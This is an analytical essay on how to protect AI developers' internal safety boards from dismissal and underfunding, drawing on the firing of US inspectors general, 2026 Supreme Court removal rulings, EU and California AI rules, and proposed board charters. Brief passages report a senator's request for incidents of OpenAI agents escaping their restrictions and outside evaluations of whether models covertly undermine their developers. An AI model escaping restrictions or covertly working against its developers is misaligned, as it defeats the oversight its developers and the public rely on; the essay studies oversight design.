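On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they learned of it from a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to the president that Congress had received neither notice nor reasons. Their letter, which put the number of offices at 18, had received no reply by September, according to CBS News.

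Eight of the inspectors sued. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. Courts usually order reinstatement only to prevent harm that money cannot repair. The president could have given the reinstated inspectors proper notice and removed them again 30 days later, and she did not think losing those 30 days in office was such a harm (Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) quotes the ruling).

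The judge left open whether the eight inspectors should receive back pay. In July 2026 both sides were preparing to ask her for a final judgment, and no later ruling appears to be public. If a court awarded only the pay for the missing 30 days, an inspector on $200,000 a year would receive about $16,000. That amount may not deter an employer who is determined to remove a monitor.

Meanwhile the president filled some of the posts. By the time of the ruling, the Senate had confirmed a former senior adviser to the head of the Department of Veterans Affairs as that department's inspector general. The president also replaced the acting inspector at the Department of Education, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. Government Executive reports that he is allowed to replace acting inspectors if the new person already works in an inspector's office.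 Even if the dismissed inspectors won completely in court two years later, they could not recover the investigations they would have run in the meantime.

The inspectors had a right to a procedure but no effective way to get their jobs back, and a president willing to accept the criticism could ignore the procedure. A company could easily repeat this weakness by promising only to explain any removal from its safety board.

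Judge Reyes's reasoning would not apply to every safety board. Thirty days made little difference to an inspector whose investigations last for years. If a company plans to release a model next week, a 30-day notice period would keep a member critical of the release on the board for that vote, provided someone could enforce it before the launch. The executive could still replace that member with a friendlier one before the next model.

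### The Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026

Independent agencies once offered stronger protection against dismissal. Congress gave the members of many such agencies fixed terms and let the president remove them only for "cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had accepted this arrangement since *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court of the United States held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. It also argued that a president who cannot dismiss officials cannot fairly take the blame for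 what they do. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal by the president and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

Dozens of other agencies have similar rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as now legally precarious. Congress had also discussed protecting inspectors general from removal without good cause, a reform that would now be much harder to defend in court.

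The Federal Reserve is the exception. The president had tried to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the court upheld the governors' protection 5–4, relying on the long history of independent national banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a governor must receive notice and a hearing before removal takes effect. Courts may also keep a governor in office while the case continues. The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removing Cook.

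The president skipped a legally required procedure both when he fired the inspectors general and when he tried to fire Cook, but only Cook kept her position. She had a 14-year term and could be removed only for cause, so a court had a substantial right to protect while it considered the facts, whereas the inspectors general were entitled only to a month's notice.

#### What this means for a company

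*Slaughter* rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a private company from promising tenure to its safety board. The argument about accountability is also weaker in a company. A chief executive might say that nobody can run a company while surrounded by people they cannot dismiss, but chief executives answer to directors. The directors could take over the power to remove safety board members, so somebody would still be accountable for the decision.

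A later case suggests that advisers may be easier to protect than decision-makers. Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the US disaster relief agency, challenged her dismissal, and in July 2026 a federal judge held that *Slaughter* had not ended Congress's power to protect lower-ranking officials. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, defend this result, arguing that a superior can always override such an official, so protecting the official's job takes no power away from the president. The chief executive can likewise override the SAG, so giving its members secure terms would take away very little of the chief executive's authority, and refusing them tenure would be harder to justify than refusing it to a board with a veto.

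Baker and colleagues also report that the president can now remove at will the members of the board that hears most federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and that the administration has stripped job protection from the lawyers who draft the board's decisions. The board's two remaining members have ruled that they cannot hear appeals from any employee whom an agency can describe as an officer under the Constitution. Even an employee with an excellent case may have to bring it to people who depend on the employer. A company safety board member who appeals to the personnel department or the chief executive has the same problem.

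### What AI law protects

#### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code divides responsibility for severe risks between an oversight committee and senior managers. Under the code, companies should give the people responsible "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. Companies should also give staff who assess those risks enough independence to reach an unbiased view.

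Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks, if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise covers poor evaluations and hostile treatment as well as dismissal. But it applies to people who go to the authorities, whereas a safety board member's ordinary work is to report unwelcome findings to executives.

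The code does not set terms of office for safety board members or limit the grounds for removing them. A company could replace every employee on its staff committee each year and still have a well-funded committee with clear responsibilities. A member could cite the line about independence in an argument, but it would be difficult to prove that losing a single committee seat had breached it.

#### California's SB 53

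California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some safety staff since January 2026. It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include most members of a staff committee. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act.

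The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, so a SAG member's written warning to the chief executive could qualify. But the act, like OpenAI's May 2026 framework, covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. A member who thinks a model needs two more months of work but cannot point to a danger on that scale may have no protection. The act also does not list outside evaluators as recipients, which would matter to someone dismissed over communications with METR, as Tomek Korbak says he was.

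Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update, and must tell its officers and directors about the reports and its response at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This gives SAG members a route to the directors that OpenAI's own rules lack, but if a launch is a week away, the directors may not hear about a concern until after it.

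SB 53 deals better with the problem that defeated the inspectors general. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee without the report. This is considerably easier for the employee than having to prove the company's motive unaided, which is still the difficulty with the ban on interfering with Boeing's unit members.

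The act protects a member's seat only indirectly. Suppose a SAG member reports a serious danger, keeps the same salary and job title, and is not reappointed when the one-year term ends. The member could call this retaliation. The company would answer that the term had ended, that it expects membership to rotate, and that the member lost no pay. Members who have reported nothing have no claim, so an executive who expects a report can replace them first. Outside members who are not employees have none of these protections.

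A company can use SB 53 to give its safety board more protection. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. If a company promised board members three-year terms and removal only for cause in its framework, dismissing one early without cause could be a violation. The company could later delete the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's current SB 53 framework contains no such promise.

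### The budget

A monitor whose job and seat are secure can still lack the resources to investigate. The GDPR requires employers to give data protection officers the necessary resources, but European authorities found in 2023 that a lack of resources was one of the problems officers faced. People can disagree about what is necessary, and the employer's view usually determines how many people the officer can hire.

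Under US law, the president's budget must show Congress both the amount each inspector general requested and the amount the president proposes. An inspector general can add a comment if the president proposes less and that would seriously hinder the work. This doesn't guarantee any money, but it shows a proposed cut to Congress, which can reverse it.

Executives can withhold money that internal monitors rely on without dismissing any of them. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several of their websites went offline.

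Computing power may be the scarce resource at an AI company, which needs it both to test a model's dangers and to train the next model. The European code is unusual in naming computing power among the resources that risk staff should have. But it lets the company decide how much to provide, and it does not require the company to publish how much its safety board requested and received.

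## Proposed rules for AI developers' boards and the objections to them

Most proposals for AI developers' safety boards borrow from existing institutions, such as corporate audit departments, central banks and Meta's Oversight Board. Some would only improve the advice executives receive, while others would let a board stop a launch the executives want.

### Ethics boards with a contract

Schuett and colleagues set out options for an ethics board without recommending a single design. They think it will often be wise for a formation committee to make the first appointments, because choosing well takes time and expertise. Members could serve fixed terms, as on Meta's board, where members serve three-year terms that they can renew twice. They could work unpaid, claim expenses or draw a full salary. Unpaid service suits only a board with light duties, because reviewing a complicated launch takes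 a lot of time.

A board that is legally separate from the company could make binding decisions under a contract. The contract might let the company's directors override a decision only if they reach the same majority as the board. If seven of nine board members voted to block a launch, seven of nine directors would have to vote to release the model. A board that can only advise has weaker options, such as publishing its advice or threatening to resign.

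A board's procedures can also keep it from acting. If it can meet only at the company's request, it can't respond to an emergency, and if it needs a very large majority, it may never decide anything.

The main obstacle is that few companies would agree to a binding board, as Schuett and colleagues expect, because it would reduce their power. Directors' duties to shareholders may also limit how much power they can legally hand over. This objection is weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic than at an ordinary company because both are public benefit corporations, and OpenAI's directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. A temporary delay is also easier to reconcile with directors' duties than a permanent veto, because the directors still make the final decision.

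Meta agreed to let its Oversight Board overrule it on individual posts. But restoring a post costs Meta very little, while a developer could lose a fortune if its board blocked a major model.

A safety board could also make other staff less careful. A launch team that assumes the board will catch mistakes may test less thoroughly, which would be dangerous if the board has time only for a quick check.

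### Internal auditors who report to directors

In a separate proposal, *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that AI developers should have internal auditors. These are employees who check whether a company's safeguards and procedures work, and who report to the directors instead of to senior managers. They don't decide whether to launch a model. At OpenAI, an auditor might pick five past launches and check whether staff ran the promised tests, whether the results reached the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and whether anyone changed the model afterwards.

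This would help part-time directors, who otherwise depend on what managers tell them. Schuett and colleagues think that managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, and that internal auditors and outside reviewers will probably give the most objective information.

Schuett concedes that auditors would slow the company down and that there is little evidence of their benefits. They would also still be employees of the company they audit. The usual answer is for directors to appoint the head of audit, approve the budget and control dismissal, which resembles the direct reporting line that some banks gave their risk officers. Even a well-protected auditor can mostly establish only whether a company followed its rules and whether its controls work, so someone else has to judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

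### Safety teams modelled on independent agencies

Caputo wants directors to have enough power to stand up to the chief executive, and safety teams to report directly to the directors. The teams would be protected from dismissal, the directors would ratify their appointments, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. He points out that changing the SAG's members every year leaves little room for institutional memory, though he doesn't ask AI companies for terms as long as the Federal Reserve's.

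Caputo accepts that this would complicate decisions and use resources that could otherwise help deliver the benefits of AI. He also cites a more basic objection from Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that a chief executive can remove any internal team unless something in the company's fundamental structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo agrees, so he wants both levels, but he doubts that even both would always be enough.

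The protected fund would also have to include a guaranteed amount of computing power, which would make it much larger than a fund for staff alone. If a company employs 20 safety reviewers at a total cost of $1 million each per year, a $100 million trust would cover five years of employment costs. But reviewers also need computing power to run tests, and if executives still allocate it, they can withhold it from the team without touching the trust.

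### Ending the chief executive's override

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who decides, because outsiders can't tell which body there, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

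Removing the override would make the SAG's advice binding, but it could backfire if nothing else changed. OpenAI's chief executive would still appoint the members for a year at a time and choose the chair. An executive who can ignore a critic has less reason to keep the critic off the committee. If the committee had a veto, the executive might choose more agreeable people. The override should therefore be removed only if the executive also loses control of appointments.

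A veto would also give executives a reason to avoid the committee. They could call a new model a minor update, use it widely inside the company before launching it, or release it in stages that each look too small to need a review. The institute separately asks OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company. The best defence is to let the committee decide what it reviews. The SAG already decides this for new products when it is unclear whether the rules cover them. Broadening that power would mean more reviews, many of them of harmless updates.

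### Outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but has another employer. OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help confirm safety claims and expose blind spots. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar promise, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

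Ten days later, OpenAI still hadn't named a partner or set terms of access, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. It announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

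| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI may withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
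| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what Schuett's internal auditors would do. He still thinks the pilot is worth having. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes on-site work to find out how well the company's tests detect deception and other bad behaviour.

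Access to employees is one of the biggest gaps between the pilot and the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. An evaluator who can't talk to staff may never hear about abandoned tests or results that nobody wrote up. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which might well deter a worried employee from making contact.

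OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Some limits on access are reasonable because evaluators may also work with rival companies. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams, which gives it some control over who inspects it as well as what they see.

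#### The dispute with Apollo

Apollo sent a team of six. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo soon made its concerns public. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

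Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen as saying that evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. The talks were still under way as of 5 December.

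Chen's list is substantial, and the dispute may be partly about timing, because Apollo planned to work in two stages. But evidence from one training run can't show that models never tried to undermine their developers during everyday use inside the company, which is one of the claims Apollo is supposed to test. Nightingale thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, which would still be useful.

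Outside investigators can lack time as well as access. According to Mother Jones, those who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong. METR's standard is that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and systems as an employee studying similar questions. They would also need enough weeks to use that access.

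#### Experts without ties to the industry

Few people know enough to evaluate an advanced model, and many of them have worked for the companies they would evaluate. Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Paul Christiano of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was once a trustee of Anthropic's trust.

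Financial ties could be just as much of a problem. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

A rule that bars board members from holding shares in the developer or consulting for it, and requires a cooling-off period after such ties end, would be more workable than banning everyone with a past connection, which would exclude too much knowledge. The rule would also reserve some seats for people from fields such as aviation safety or computer security. They would need help with the technical details at first, but they would have fewer friends in the AI industry and less hope of a job in it.

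### Staff elections and a shared fund

Employees could elect some members of a staff committee by secret ballot, so that those members wouldn't owe their seats to the chief executive. One objection is that the voters own shares, and most of OpenAI's staff backed Altman against the directors in 2023. But Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so staff opinion may be more divided than it looked then. A ballot would at least give worried employees a chance to elect someone who shares their concerns.

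A shared fund would make reviewers less financially dependent on any one developer. Several developers would pay into it under a fixed formula, and an independent manager would use it to hire reviewers and assign them to companies, much as Gujarat's reform did with pollution auditors. If five companies paid equally and one stopped, the reviewers' income would fall by 20%, whereas a reviewer with a single client could lose all of its income. A body that serves several companies can also build expertise and spread its costs, which Schuett and colleagues count as an advantage of external boards.

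The fund's weak point is its manager. If the companies appoint the manager together, reviewers may become afraid of offending the industry as a whole. Reviewers who move between rivals could also carry secrets from one to another. Having a separate team for each company would reduce that risk but lose some of the shared expertise.

### When a protected board is wrong

A board that nobody can dismiss may make bad decisions for years. The public will also blame its members for any disaster they allow, but probably won't notice the benefits they delay.

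Suppose a two-month delay costs $200 million and a disaster would do $20 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Board members who expect blame only for disasters might insist on the delay even if it lowered the chance by a tenth of a point, spending $200 million to prevent an average of $20 million in harm. But if the disaster would do $2 trillion of harm, the same tenth of a point would be worth $2 billion, and they would be right to insist. Much of the argument about overcautious boards is therefore about how bad the worst outcome could be.

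Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful board needs oversight too, and suggest a central organisation that would supervise the boards of several companies. That might help with negligence or corruption, but the central organisation would itself need supervision. Limiting the board's power seems more practical. The board's rules could require it to publish its reasons and name the evidence that would change its mind, and could let the directors overrule it openly.

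### Government oversight and trusted insiders

Some critics see little use in debating committee rules, because a company can weaken any rule it wrote for itself. Caputo proposes internal reforms, but he thinks that outside regulation would still be necessary and that democratic oversight is the better protection.

Governments have powers that a staff committee lacks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. But the department acted after the release and under an export-control directive. A government concerned with national security may also overlook other dangers or use its power for political ends.

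Governments also depend on companies for information. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. The senator also asked whether the company had withheld any information from METR and Redwood, another outside research group, during their investigation. A regulator would need such answers before a launch, and a well-informed internal board could supply them. The Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing's engineers suggests that a regulator would end up using insiders anyway, so the insiders' independence would still matter.

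Others would rely more on insiders whom the executive trusts. They hear about problems early and can change a plan before anyone has committed to it, and the theory of friendly boards predicts that executives will tell them more. Schuett and colleagues likewise think that an internal board has little power of its own and needs good relationships to have any influence. These are strong reasons to keep trusted employees involved, but much weaker reasons to rely on them alone. The arrangement works only as long as the executive wants to hear bad news, and nobody outside the company can tell when that stops being true.

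### An example charter for a nine-member board

The charter below is for a company that wants both employees and outsiders on one safety board. "Outside directors" means the company's directors who are not its executives.

| Rule | Weakness it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five outside members choose their own successors, and the outside directors ratify them. Staff elect four employees by secret ballot. | The executive picks agreeable members | Outside members may choose people like themselves |
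| Each member serves one three-year term, and three terms end each year. | Members hope for reappointment, or the executive replaces them all at once | The board loses people as they become experienced |
| Only a two-thirds vote of the outside directors can remove a member, for listed causes and after a hearing. | The executive dismisses a member over a vote | A poor member may stay for months |
| The outside directors set employee members' pay and assignments until two years after their terms. | Managers retaliate quietly | Directors must judge work they rarely see |
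| Outside members own no company shares. Employee members swap theirs for cash. | Members lose money if a launch is late | Good candidates may refuse to give up future gains |
| Members can see what the company's risk staff see, interview anyone and use a reserved amount of computing power. | Executives withhold information or tests | Secrets may leak, and research gets less computing power |
| The board decides which launches and internal uses to review, and calls its own meetings. | Executives route decisions around it | Some harmless updates will wait |
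| A launch needs six votes. Without them it waits 30 days, and each further 30 days needs five votes for delay. | The chief executive overrides a warning | The board may delay a safe and useful model |
| The outside directors can overrule a delay by a two-thirds vote, but must publish their reasons within a week. | A mistaken board answers to no one | Directors may side with the executive |

A researcher on the board might think a model's safeguards need another two months of work. If the researcher and three other members vote against the launch, it gets only five votes and has to wait 30 days, which the board can use to run tests that address their concerns. To delay the launch for a second month, the researcher has to persuade one more member, because a longer delay requires a majority.

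An executive who had won over all four employees would still need two of the five outside members to approve a launch immediately. The charter's most obvious weakness is that the executive could instead appeal to the outside directors. If those directors owe their seats to the executive, they may overrule the board every time, and the only penalty is having to explain themselves in public. At OpenAI, the SSC could take over this role, but its published terms don't protect its members from replacement either.

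Finding the members would be harder than paying them. Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues described it, or about $0.9 million per member including support. At that rate, a nine-member board would cost about $8 million a year, excluding computing power. That is small compared with the likely cost of delaying a major model. Filling five outside seats for single three-year terms would require about 17 people over a decade. Five developers with the same charter would need about 83, or fewer if some people served at more than one company. Longer terms would reduce the number needed, but would also keep members in office after their knowledge was out of date.

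A company could adopt these rules and repeal them a year later. Repeal would be harder if the company put the rules in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, or in an agreement with a public authority, but executives have little reason to volunteer for either. OpenAI accepted binding terms for its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when it needed two attorneys general not to object to its reorganisation. A regulator that wanted rules like these would probably have to wait for a similar opportunity.
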